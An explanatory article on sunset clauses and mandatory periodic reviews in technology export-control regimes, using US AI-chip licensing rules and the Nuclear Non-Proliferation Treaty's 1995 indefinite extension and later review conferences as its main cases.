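# Sunset clauses and mandatory periodic review in technology control regimes

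## How expiry dates and review duties work

A sunset clause ends a law, control or mandate on a set date unless someone renews it. A mandatory periodic review is a duty to re-examine a control at set intervals, but the control stays in force if the reviewers reach no agreement. Governments have written both into rules restricting dangerous or strategic technology, from nuclear material to the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI).

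Many of these rules are export controls, which require government permission, usually a licence, before an item or technology goes abroad. They mostly cover dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. A government publishes a control list of the items that need a licence and often defines the entries by technical thresholds. The main entry for AI chips on the American list is 3A090, and officials use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power, to decide what the controls cover. A supplier state is one that controls exports of a technology, and an importing state is one that depends on receiving it.

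A recent American rule has most of these parts. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, put the rule into force on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with US headquarters. They also need one for any destination if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, but the control does not expire on that date.

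Importing states care how long a control or a permission lasts because a data centre costs a great deal at the start and earns the money back over years. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A licence that may expire before a loan is repaid is weak support for that loan, and lenders have already begun to take this risk into account. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) describes a loan of up to US$3.1 billion to Zankore, an Indonesian company that buys chips and rents out their computing power. Its banks are weighing the chance that Washington will delay, deny or withdraw the licences. The lead banks' effort to spread the loan among other lenders has stalled, and Zankore has not drawn on it. Citi and JPMorgan went further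 and put US chip-export terms into a loan for Bridge Data Centres, according to Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

### Four features of a dated control

Most of the theory of expiry dates comes from the study of domestic legislation. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default, since a temporary law ends unless legislators renew it, while a permanent one continues until they repeal it. Legislators can overturn either default, so whether a rule has an end date is a poor guide to how long it will last. Congress gave the US Bankruptcy Act of 1800 a five-year term and repealed it after three. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips with no end date. It announced that May that it would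 not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, began with a limited term, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

The default still matters because it determines which side has to pass a law. Gersen points out that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. Supporters of a permanent control can keep it by blocking repeal, but if the control expires, they have to assemble a coalition again to renew it.

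Four features are enough to compare arrangements: what the date applies to, the default outcome, the renewal rule and the interval. People often overlook the first, but it can reverse the effect of expiry, since trade becomes freer when a control expires and more restricted when a permission does.

| What carries the date | What follows if nobody acts | Who usually loses by a lapse |
|---|---|---|
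| A control | The restriction ends | The supplier state |
| The legal authority behind controls | Officials lose the power to impose or enforce them, unless another law supplies it | The supplier state |
| A permission | The restriction applies again to whoever held the permission | The importing state and the exporting firms |
| A suspension of a control | The restriction returns | The importing state and the exporting firms |

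Two other devices look like expiry dates. Under a snapback rule, suspended restrictions return automatically unless a vote keeps them suspended. During a lock-in period, officials may not loosen or otherwise change a control. When the period ends, they may change it, but it stays the same until they do.

Sunset clauses and mandatory reviews differ in their default outcome, which is what happens if nobody acts or no agreement is reached by the deadline. One American review duty, cited by Gersen, requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its telecommunications regulations in every even-numbered year and ask whether competition has made any of them unnecessary. A regulation that the commission leaves alone stays in force, whereas one with a sunset clause would expire unless renewed. Legislators can also combine the two devices. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in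 the States*, note that sunset provisions in American states frequently allow or require a preliminary review before the final one, so that somebody has looked at the evidence before the vote.

Regimes also differ in who must agree to a renewal, which may be a majority, every member of an international body, or one government alone. A unanimity requirement protects the default. Any single member can end a control that expires unless every member renews it, or preserve one that continues unless every member agrees to change it. Two regimes with the same members and voting rule can therefore give the veto to a control's opponents in one case and its supporters in the other.

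The length of the interval affects both the number of decisions and how people behave between them. Gersen reasons that when a law has only three years to run, its opponents have little reason to seek early repeal, since blocking renewal takes less effort. With ten years to run, those affected can be expected to treat the law as permanent and lobby for or against repeal from the start, until expiry is so near that early repeal is no longer worth the effort. A long interval helps firms plan but leaves mistakes in place for longer.

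### The case for an end date

The oldest argument for expiry dates is that they force legislators to reconsider. Alexander Hamilton used it in the *Federalist Papers* to defend the clause of the US Constitution that limits army appropriations to two years. He argued that Congress would have to debate the army again and vote in public, and that the opposition would have a regular chance to raise the alarm. Expiry dates do at least put matters on the agenda. Gersen cites a finding that in 1992 expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs.

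Gersen puts more weight on information. Legislators who decide in stages know at least as much at the second stage as they did at the first. If a question has a right answer that depends on facts, reconsidering it raises the chance of finding that answer. The gain is largest when the first decision was a guess and smallest when it was probably correct, because then renewal takes effort and gives opponents another chance to defeat a good policy. Expiry dates are well suited to new risks. People tend to overestimate recent and vivid dangers, and politicians under pressure will usually act regardless of advice, so an end date lets them act without a long commitment. This reasoning seems to suit control lists, since a numerical threshold stays fixed as the technology changes. It also extends to agreements between states. Gersen cites a model by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in which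 uncertainty leads negotiators to make agreements in several stages.

An end date also makes a restriction easier to accept, because opponents have less to fear if it lasts three years than if it lasts indefinitely. Gersen expects temporary laws to be easier for their sponsors to enact the first time. Fagan, in *Law and the Limits of Government* (2013), gives reduced opposition as one reason why legislatures choose expiry, along with getting more information from lobby groups and leaving later legislatures to bear the political consequences. Research for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that governments used both sunset and review clauses to win approval for controversial bills, including counterterrorism laws. The drawback is that an end date also eases the passage of bad controls.

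Gersen has only anecdotes, not comprehensive data, on how much reconsideration takes place, and the anecdotes are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers. It let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen's main test case is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which put federal money behind insurers for three years. In theory, lobbyists who know they must come back for a renewal have reason to be honest. In the hearings, however, insurers said that terrorism, unlike natural disasters, was uniquely uninsurable, although the industry had spent years seeking similar federal support for natural disasters. Gersen concedes that this counts against part of the theory. Congress renewed the programme in 2005, but with higher thresholds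 for federal help and a new end date.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, is more sceptical and denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen's examples still support the more modest claim that an expiry date prompts a review. Whether anyone uses the new evidence in that review depends on the politics at the time.

Temporary rules are also hard to learn from because people behave differently when they expect a rule to lapse. Gersen gives the example of a short tax holiday, in which firms cram in years of activity and legislators conclude that the measure works better than it does. Where a temporary law demands costly changes, firms may wait for it to lapse, which makes the measure look worse than it is. Chip buyers have the same incentives. They will stockpile if they expect a permission to lapse and postpone purchases if they expect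 a restriction to lapse, so sales figures from the trial period would mislead the officials deciding on renewal.

### The case against

The most obvious drawback is uncertainty. Oh points out in *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) that the expectation of renewal matters to an investor as much as renewal itself. Suppose that a permission lasts one year and has a 90% chance of renewal each time. Its chance of surviving five renewals is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and its chance of surviving ten is about 35%. To have a 90% chance of surviving five, it would need a chance of nearly 98% at each renewal.

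The calculation assumes that the chance of renewal is the same every year, that a refusal is final, and that each decision is independent of those before it. The result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. If the supplier government is instead one of two types, one that always renews and one that never does, and the importer puts 90% on the first, then the first renewal shows which type it is, and the chance of getting all five is still 90%. Real governments presumably fall somewhere between these cases, so a record of uneventful renewals should make the importer more confident of the next one, though an election can make that record much less informative.

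The same doubt lowers what a permission is worth today. Gersen writes the present value of a certain, permanent benefit as v/(1 − δ), where v is the yearly benefit and δ is the discount factor, the value now of one unit received next year. If the benefit continues each year only with probability p, its present value is v/(1 − δp). With δ at 0.95, a certain permission is worth 20 years' benefit, but with p at 0.9 it is worth about 6.9. A one-in-ten yearly risk of losing the benefit therefore removes roughly two-thirds of the permission's value, even if no government has yet refused anything.

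The second drawback is repeated bargaining. Every renewal that needs a party's consent gives that party leverage and tempts it into brinkmanship, withholding agreement until close to the deadline to extract a concession. For example, two parties, A and B, must both agree to a renewal. A would lose 10 from a lapse and B would lose 2, so renewal saves them 12 in total. If they split that equally, each is 6 better off than under a lapse. A would gain 10 from renewal and B only 2, so A has to concede 4 to B. If A has a fallback that cuts its loss from a lapse to 2, such as another supplier or a long grace period, each side gains 2 from renewal and A concedes nothing.

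In general, A concedes half the difference between the two losses. This assumes that both sides know the losses, that B gains as much from a concession as A gives up, that delay hurts neither side, and that they split the gains equally, a convention that represents equal bargaining strength. A tougher or more patient B would get more. So would a B that benefits from a lapse, as an importing state might when a control ends. If B stands to gain 2, the concession rises to 6. If renewal does not require B's consent, A does not need to concede anything to B. If a lapse would cause the same losses at every renewal, A concedes each time, so it gives up much more with a one-year interval than with a five-year one.

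James Madison raised an early version of this objection when Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the approach of each date would bring lobbying, faction and instability. Gersen thinks the point about lobbying is open to challenge. Interest groups pay only for the duration they expect, so a short-lived law is worth less to them and need not attract more lobbying in total. If there is extra waste, Gersen expects it to come from smaller groups that can afford to lobby for a temporary law but not a permanent one.

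That reply works well for parties who can adjust before they commit, but it is much weaker for an owner who has already built the data centre. Losing access to chips might cost that owner 2 before construction and 10 once the building is up and the loan is drawn. The investment that the permission was meant to encourage therefore gives the other side leverage at the next renewal.

The last drawback of a sunset clause is that a law can lapse by accident, because legislatures can run out of time to renew it for reasons unrelated to its merits. Many powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and counterterrorism law of 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress had not settled their renewal as the deadline approached, so it passed a three-month extension and renewed most of them in March 2006. But it repeatedly let the Export Administration Act lapse, though that was for decades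 the statute behind American controls on dual-use exports. Under a mandatory review, the same inattention leaves the control in force with the thresholds last agreed.

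## The 1995 decision to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in March 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. When its members made it permanent in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons received a stronger review system and promises about disarmament in exchange. Participants disagreed about whether they had made a good trade.

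Bunn (1994), an American lawyer who worked on the treaty in the 1960s, describes it as a three-part bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to pass weapons to anyone and, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All members agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy, but to supply nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under inspection. The treaty is therefore also an agreement between supplier and importing states about export controls.

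Article X.2 required a conference twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force to decide whether it "shall continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, whether or not they attended, which in 1995 meant 90 of 178.

### Why the first term was limited

The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the treaty, wanted it to last indefinitely. Their identical drafts of August 1967 set no expiry date but let a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. American officials expected objections to the lack of a time limit. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* quotes a February 1967 briefing paper in which they proposed to offer instead a review conference after five years, where non-nuclear states could call the nuclear powers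 to account.

The United States' allies were not satisfied. A senior West German official told the Americans that the treaty might keep German industry from staying abreast of modern technology. Bunn explains that West Germany and Italy also worried about their security, because they relied on their alliance with the United States instead of their own nuclear weapons, and that alliance might not last forever. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against locking future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Neutral Switzerland thought an unlimited commitment was hardly conceivable in such a fast-changing field. It added that non-nuclear states could not tie their hands indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arsenals. Developing countries made a similar argument in 1995.

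In October 1967 Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving. The Soviet Union refused to allow such an easy exit. In January 1968 the two superpowers offered the compromise that became Article X.2, which kept the idea of successive terms but replaced each state's freedom to leave at the end of a term with one collective decision on extension. Germany had wanted a term of five to ten years. Even after the compromise, Australia's prime minister opposed giving up the nuclear option for 25 years, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The 25-year figure seems to have been chosen without much calculation. Onderco cites the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker's explanation that the nuclear age was itself barely 25 years old.

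The drafters of Article X.2 did not specify what would happen if the conference failed to produce a majority. In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Nigeria's delegate at the United Nations both spoke of the treaty as expiring in 1995. Graham, then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied the following year in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that it would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. No government had argued during the negotiations for an end after 25 years, and Egypt had accepted the clause on the understanding that it could not terminate the treaty. Graham's reading suited his employer, and he acknowledged that an earlier commentator had found the text ambiguous. The uncertainty mattered for bargaining because a group that blocked a majority could not know whether it would end the treaty or leave it in force permanently.

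### The conference

By 1995 the states that had insisted on a limited term no longer wanted one. Onderco attributes the change partly to American military assistance and nuclear guarantees and partly to a shift in European attitudes, especially in Germany. Opposition to making the treaty permanent now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances. Many of its members complained that the nuclear powers had done too little about disarmament.

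Representatives of 175 parties met in New York from 17 April to 12 May. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided. In *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, he and Randy Rydell, a UN official, describe a long campaign by Russia and the Western nuclear powers that included visits to almost every member (Dhanapala and Rydell 2005). They write that these governments, once they had settled on indefinite extension, cared more about collecting votes than about the arguments for it.

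Members had until 5 May to submit proposals. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three:

- Canada proposed indefinite extension without conditions, on behalf of 103 parties. Eight more joined later, bringing the total to 111. Most came from the Western and Eastern groups, but many non-aligned states signed too.
- Mexico, alone, proposed indefinite extension together with disarmament goals and tougher reviews.
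- Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed rolling periods of 25 years. Three more states joined them.

Nobody submitted a proposal for the remaining option, a single fixed period. Various delegations had suggested a period of 25 years or less, but no regional or political group took up the idea. Some non-aligned states had earlier suggested extending the treaty for only about two years, to force the nuclear powers to finish a ban on nuclear tests. Bunn had warned that this could defeat the treaty's purpose, because governments unsure whether it would survive might spend the two years preparing to build their own weapons. He also doubted that the treaty's text allowed a second extension conference. Without one, the treaty might have ended in 1997.

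Rolling extension could take two forms. Under a "green-light" version, the treaty would lapse after each period unless the parties voted to continue it, while under a "red-light" version it would continue unless they voted to end it. Bunn had recommended the red-light form as a fallback that preserved the non-nuclear states' leverage, and Indonesia's draft used it. So even under the main alternative to permanence, the treaty's critics would have needed a majority to end it. Malaysia's delegate supported the draft but conceded that it would in effect have extended the treaty indefinitely.

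The delegates also disagreed over how to vote. Some governments, including a few that supported indefinite extension, wanted a secret ballot, and the conference never settled the matter. Malaysia's delegate maintained afterwards that a secret vote would have produced a different result. That is impossible to check, but for Canada's draft to fail, at least 22 of its 111 sponsors would have had to withdraw their support, even if no other party had voted for it. Dhanapala and Rydell say the result was not certain in advance, because Mexico's text appealed to many of the same sponsors. Mexico was also proposing to make the treaty permanent, so the open question was what would accompany permanence.

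Opponents of indefinite extension never united. South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons and only recently joined the treaty, had sounded out support for a rolling extension at an earlier preparatory meeting. It failed to win over enough non-aligned states and came under American pressure, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, announced support for indefinite extension. He also proposed a stronger review process and a statement of principles to serve as a "yardstick" for the treaty's performance. A week later, non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, but did not agree on a common position.

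Canada's side could have won a vote by then, but Dhanapala kept looking for a way to avoid one. He thought that a split over how long the treaty should last would signal weak confidence in it. Bunn had similarly warned the year before that the losers of a narrow vote "might go home mad and even withdraw". Dhanapala concluded that many non-nuclear states mainly feared losing leverage over disarmament, and that a stronger review process might restore some of it. He asked the South Africans to turn Nzo's ideas into two documents, and negotiated the wording in a private group of 25 states. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, pressed for explicit links between these documents and the extension.

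On 11 May the conference adopted the whole package without a vote. The extension decision rested on a statement that a majority favoured indefinite extension, so a government could let the decision pass without endorsing extension itself. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes this as a consensus that a majority existed. Several governments drew this distinction immediately after the adoption. Malaysia declared that there was no consensus for indefinite extension, Syria refused to agree to it unless Israel joined the treaty, and Jordan said it still preferred the Indonesian draft but had deferred to the majority.

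### What the package contained

The package had four parts. The extension was legally binding. Dhanapala called the decisions on reviews and on principles "politically binding", meaning that governments had committed to them without changing the treaty.

The decision on reviews kept the five-yearly conferences and added three preparatory meetings before each one, each normally lasting ten days. Preparatory meetings had dealt mainly with procedure, but would now also make recommendations and discuss how to carry out the treaty. The conferences were to set out future work as well as judge the past five years.

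The decision on principles and objectives contained the disarmament promises. The table compares them with what non-aligned governments had been seeking, according to Bunn and to Dhanapala and Rydell.

| What non-aligned states sought | What they had when the conference ended |
|---|---|
| An end to nuclear tests | A promise to complete a test-ban treaty in 1996 |
| An end to production of nuclear material for weapons | A promise of immediate negotiations and their "early conclusion", with no date |
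| Elimination of nuclear weapons by a set date | "Systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce them, with no date or number |
| Legally binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons | A Security Council resolution, and agreement to consider further steps |

The same decision also benefited supplier states. Kimball and Rydell note that it strengthened support for making inspection of all of an importing state's nuclear material a condition of any new supply arrangement. Developing countries had long complained that export controls and sanctions conflicted with their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and had asked for more money for uses such as medicine and agriculture. Dhanapala and Rydell report no significant progress on either issue before the conference.

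Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored the last part, a resolution on the Middle East. It endorsed a regional zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and urged states there to accept IAEA inspection. The Acronym Institute reported at the time that it was a weaker version of a text from 14 Arab states. Jordan regretted that it did not call on Israel by name to join the treaty. Without the resolution, the Arab governments would probably have forced a vote.

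The conference's other task was to review the previous five years, but it could not agree on a declaration, even though it had just strengthened the review process. Dhanapala and Rydell attribute this mainly to a lack of time and the preoccupation with the extension.

### A trial period as a way to learn

Barbara Koremenos uses the NPT as the case study for a model, cited by Gersen, of why states adopt a treaty for a limited term and then make it permanent. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos argues that states often know that an agreement will benefit them but not how the benefits will be divided. A trial period lets them find out before they commit permanently.

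In the model, two states expect to share a known gain, *g*. They draft the agreement so that the first can expect to receive *m* and the second *g* − *m*. In practice the agreement may favour one of them by an unknown amount, *e*, which stays the same for as long as the agreement lasts. Each state's results also vary from one period to the next for unrelated reasons, such as a good harvest. Koremenos calls this variation noise and writes it as *u*. Leaving aside what each state would have had anyway, the results in period *t* are:

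- first state: *m* + *e* + *u*₁,ₜ
- second state: *g* − *m* − *e* + *u*₂,ₜ

It is hard to tell *e* from *u*. In a simulation by Koremenos, *g* is 8, each state expects 4, and *e* and both *u*s can be −2, 0 or 2. If one state receives 6 in the first period and the other receives 4, the agreement may favour the first state by 2 and the second may have had a good year, or the agreement may be even and the first state may have had the good year. One period's results cannot show which explanation is right, but results from several periods would help.

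The states in the model can sign a permanent agreement at once, or sign a temporary one and renegotiate when it ends. Renegotiating is a burden, but it lets them adjust the terms to restore the split they originally expected. Because the states dislike risk, they will accept that burden if the danger of a permanently lopsided deal is large enough. In the simulation, they prefer a permanent agreement when the chance of a lopsided split is 60%, and switch to a temporary one as the chance rises towards certainty. More noise makes a temporary agreement less attractive, because the states learn too little from it to justify renegotiating. If they do choose a temporary agreement, more noise makes its best length longer.

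In 1967, Germany, Italy and Switzerland said they did not know what the treaty would do to their industries or their security. A limited term gave them a way to accept it. Koremenos (2019) argues more broadly, in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, that a limited term can make a commitment credible under uncertainty. The Europeans' later change of mind also looks like learning, but American guarantees may have contributed to it. If Washington compensated its allies outside the treaty, their support in 1995 does not show that the treaty alone had turned out well for them.

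The model fits the 1995 decision less well. In the model, renegotiation reopens the terms, but Article X.2 let the conference decide only how long the treaty would last. Graham pointed out that the conference could not attach new conditions without a formal amendment, which needed the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. The parties therefore put their adjustments in side documents with no legal force. The model also has both sides returning to no agreement if renegotiation fails, but in 1995 nobody could be sure that would happen.

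Malaysia's delegate told the conference that the two largest nuclear powers held 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970, and that the other nuclear states' total had risen from 400 to almost 1,200. On those figures, the trial period had gone badly for states that joined in the hope of disarmament, and Koremenos's model implies that they would insist on better terms before making the treaty permanent. The nuclear powers could answer that the Cold War had driven the build-up and was now over, and that Washington and Moscow had since agreed to large cuts. After 25 years, the two sides still disagreed about whether the growth in arsenals reflected *e* or *u* in Koremenos's model.

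Finally, in Koremenos's model the two sides' relative bargaining power stays constant. But one group of states demanded the deadline in 1967 and a different group used it in 1995, when the critics faced an organised majority. The model explains why the treaty originally had a fixed term better than it explains the conditions on which the parties gave that up.

### What the deadline was worth

The timing of the concessions is the best evidence that the deadline won them. The Security Council adopted its resolution on security assurances to non-nuclear states on 11 April, six days before the conference opened. In the test-ban talks, the United States dropped its demand to be allowed to leave the ban after ten years, and Britain and France stopped insisting on being allowed to test in exceptional circumstances. Dhanapala and Rydell credit American arms-control officials with seeing that the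 non-aligned states cared most about a test ban. Bunn had written in 1994 that the extension vote would give non-nuclear members real leverage for the first time since they joined.

Some of this would have happened anyway. President Clinton had supported a test ban since 1993, and the end of the Cold War had made it much easier to give up testing. The deadline probably affected the timing and details more than the basic decision. Dhanapala and Rydell describe the nuclear powers' approach as a "lowest cost strategy" and find little progress before the conference except on the test ban, a proposed ban on producing weapons material, and the assurances.

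Critics at the conference thought that the non-nuclear states had given up their only leverage. Malaysia's delegate called indefinite extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers, and Syria's said that correcting the treaty's faults would now depend entirely on those powers' good faith. The order of the exchange supports the critics, because the extension took legal effect immediately and permanently, while the disarmament promises were political and fell due later. Non-nuclear states could not reopen the extension if the promises failed. Three review conferences in a row have since ended without agreement (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*).

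Dhanapala and Rydell reply that the permanence is not absolute. A dissatisfied member can still withdraw, though they write that nobody should put "the impermanence of permanence" to the test. But a state that leaves gives its neighbours a reason to follow, which puts at risk the protection it joined for, so few governments could convincingly threaten to withdraw.

The leverage that the non-nuclear states gave up had the same weakness, because many of them would themselves have lost a great deal if the treaty had lapsed. The treaty assured them that their rivals would not build nuclear weapons. It also gave them easier access to nuclear supplies, and Bunn noted that the main suppliers could keep their restrictions in place even if the treaty ended. No single government had a veto, either. The supporters of indefinite extension already had a majority and needed the other states only to stay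 silent, to avoid a divided vote, which gave those states some leverage, but not much.

The rolling option would have brought the question back in 2020, but the threat would have been weak then too, because stopping the treaty would have required a majority. The critics had a better chance of influencing the text of the promises, but the renewal rule worked against them there as well. Malaysia and its allies asked for specific, dated commitments on a test ban, weapons material and the elimination of nuclear arms. They obtained a date only for the test ban. Malaysia's delegate complained that the nuclear powers, "seemingly confident of numbers", had rejected the rest.

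## Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences since 1995

Once the NPT had no end date, the five-yearly review became the main occasion for non-nuclear states to press for the promises made to them to be kept. *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) points out that Article VIII.3, which provides for these conferences, does not specify what document, if any, they should produce. By custom, members try to agree on a single final document that covers both the past five years and future work.

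The three preparatory meetings normally take place in successive years. The conference lasts about four weeks, and three main committees discuss disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The president then seeks a text that no member will oppose, so a single government can block it. If one does, the conference adopts a procedural report, and every obligation in the treaty continues as before. An agreed document also has little legal effect, because most members, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, do not regard it as binding. Members have agreed on a final document at four of the eleven conferences: 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010.

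### From 2000 to 2022

Prospects for the 2000 conference were poor. India and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and delegates at the preparatory meetings had not agreed on any recommendations. The conference nevertheless agreed on both a review of the past and a programme for the future. No other review conference has done both, according to *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The programme contained "13 practical steps" towards disarmament, such as bringing the test-ban treaty into force and making arms cuts irreversible. The nuclear powers also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

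Delegates had reached agreement in 2000 partly by using wording vague enough for every side to claim victory. At the 2005 conference, several nuclear-weapon states disavowed the 13 steps. Non-nuclear states wanted to build on them, but the American delegation would not accept them even as a starting point. None of the main committees could agree on a substantive text, and the conference produced only a technical report. The non-nuclear states learned that they would have to renegotiate the same commitments every five years.

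In 2010 the members avoided another failure by dividing the document. The president issued the 122-paragraph review of the past as a personal account, with disagreements noted. The members reached consensus only on a 64-point action plan, which reaffirmed the 13 steps and added measures on non-proliferation and peaceful uses. No review conference has agreed on a substantive document since.

Delegates at the 2015 conference did not see a consolidated draft until the last day. The United States then blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Hartwell and Spilman note a rival explanation for the failure, which is that so many governments disliked the draft that it might have failed even if the Middle East dispute had been settled.

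The next conference met in 2022, two years late because of the pandemic. Few people expected an agreement, but delegates came close to one. Many delegates thought the disarmament measures in the draft were feeble but would have accepted them for the sake of the treaty. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, demanded last-minute changes to the wording on Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation. The members agreed only to set up a working group to strengthen the review process.

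### The 2026 conference

The eleventh conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had expired in February. In June 2025 Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection, and in February 2026 they had begun attacking Iran again. On the first day of the conference, the American delegation objected at length to Iran's becoming a vice-president of the conference, a largely ceremonial post. Four states eventually dissociated themselves from Iran's election, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026).

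The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft on 5 May to leave time for negotiation. He revised it four times, cutting it from 13 pages to eight. At the start of the final week, he asked delegations to comment on the second revision from the beginning. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026) recounts that after two full sessions they had not finished the preamble. The third revision had 45 operative paragraphs instead of 93, and Viet asked governments to consider only whether they could accept each paragraph, not how to improve it.

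The wording on Iran changed with each stage. The first draft dealt at length with Iran's breaches of its inspection agreement and the attacks on its facilities. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the second revision supported a "diplomatic solution" and asked for cooperation over undeclared nuclear material. The third dropped that approach and added that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". In the fourth, which delegates received around midnight before the last day, the Iran paragraph was the only one in brackets, which usually mark text that is not agreed.

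According to diplomats present, as reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to be named and objected to the removal of an earlier condemnation of the attacks. Most of the disputed paragraph was a general call for compliance, and only its last clause mentioned Iran. Viet had just deleted a paragraph on North Korea, which made the reference to Iran more conspicuous.

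Viet could have put the text to the conference and made any objector speak up in public. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls this one of a president's most formidable powers, because no delegation wants to be the sole spoiler. At the closing session, Viet announced that the members could not agree and that he would not put the document forward. He later said that he wanted to remain neutral, and that nobody had blocked consensus because none existed. Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official who helped draft the stronger review process of 1995, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that China reportedly suggested withholding the document.

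Nobody therefore knows how many governments would have objected. The American delegate said afterwards that his country had been ready to accept the fourth revision and that Iran had held the members hostage. His account suggests Iran would have blocked the text as it stood, though the United States risked nothing by making these claims once the text had been withdrawn. Without the clause on Iran, the United States might have objected instead. Neither government stood to lose a treaty right or a supply of technology if the conference failed, so neither had much reason to give way as the deadline approached.

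There were plenty of other objections:

- Many non-nuclear states complained that the draft did not commit the nuclear powers to resume arms-control negotiations urgently. It called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks.
- Japan, South Korea and several European states were unhappy that Viet had deleted the passages on North Korea and on the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections.
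- The Arab Group regretted that its demands on the Middle East, on the attacks on Iran and on assurances against nuclear attack were missing.

According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states accused one another of arms racing and secret tests but cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments. The first draft had affirmed that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, the point on which critics had wanted reassurance in 1995, but this statement was later dropped. The United States also tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty but failed because most other members resisted.

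### What became of the Middle East promise

The 1995 resolution on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction helped persuade Arab governments to let the treaty be extended without a vote. At the 2000 conference, members went further and named Israel, the only state in the region outside the treaty, as one that should join. Israel did not join, and resentment at the lack of progress contributed to the failure of the 2005 conference.

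The 2010 action plan gave the Arab states a date by endorsing a regional conference in 2012. The conference never took place, and the only remedy was to complain at the next review. The 2015 draft proposed a new conference, but the United States, a sponsor of the 1995 Middle East resolution, refused its consent. Under the consensus rule, that refusal blocked the whole document and prevented the members from setting another deadline.

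Supporters of the zone then went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2018 the Assembly decided to hold a separate conference on the zone, which has met almost every year since 2019. Israel has declined to take part. Oman chaired the seventh session in November 2026, and in preparatory talks that September participants were still examining how a treaty could be structured and enforced (Tridwip, 2026, *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons*). The zone was not the main obstacle at the 2022 review. At the 2026 review, early drafts endorsed the separate conference and called on states in the region to join the NPT, but Rauf writes that the reference to Israel's obligations was almost invisible by the final version.

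After 31 years, the reviews have produced a resolution, a missed date and a new forum, but they have not established a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The promise was unusually hard to enforce because it depended on Israel, which was not a party to the treaty. Arab governments could withhold consensus from a final document, but that would have hurt the treaty's supporters more than Israel. In 1995 they had been able to threaten a divided vote on the treaty's extension, whereas later reviews let them raise the matter regularly but gave them no comparable threat.

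### Attempts to change the review

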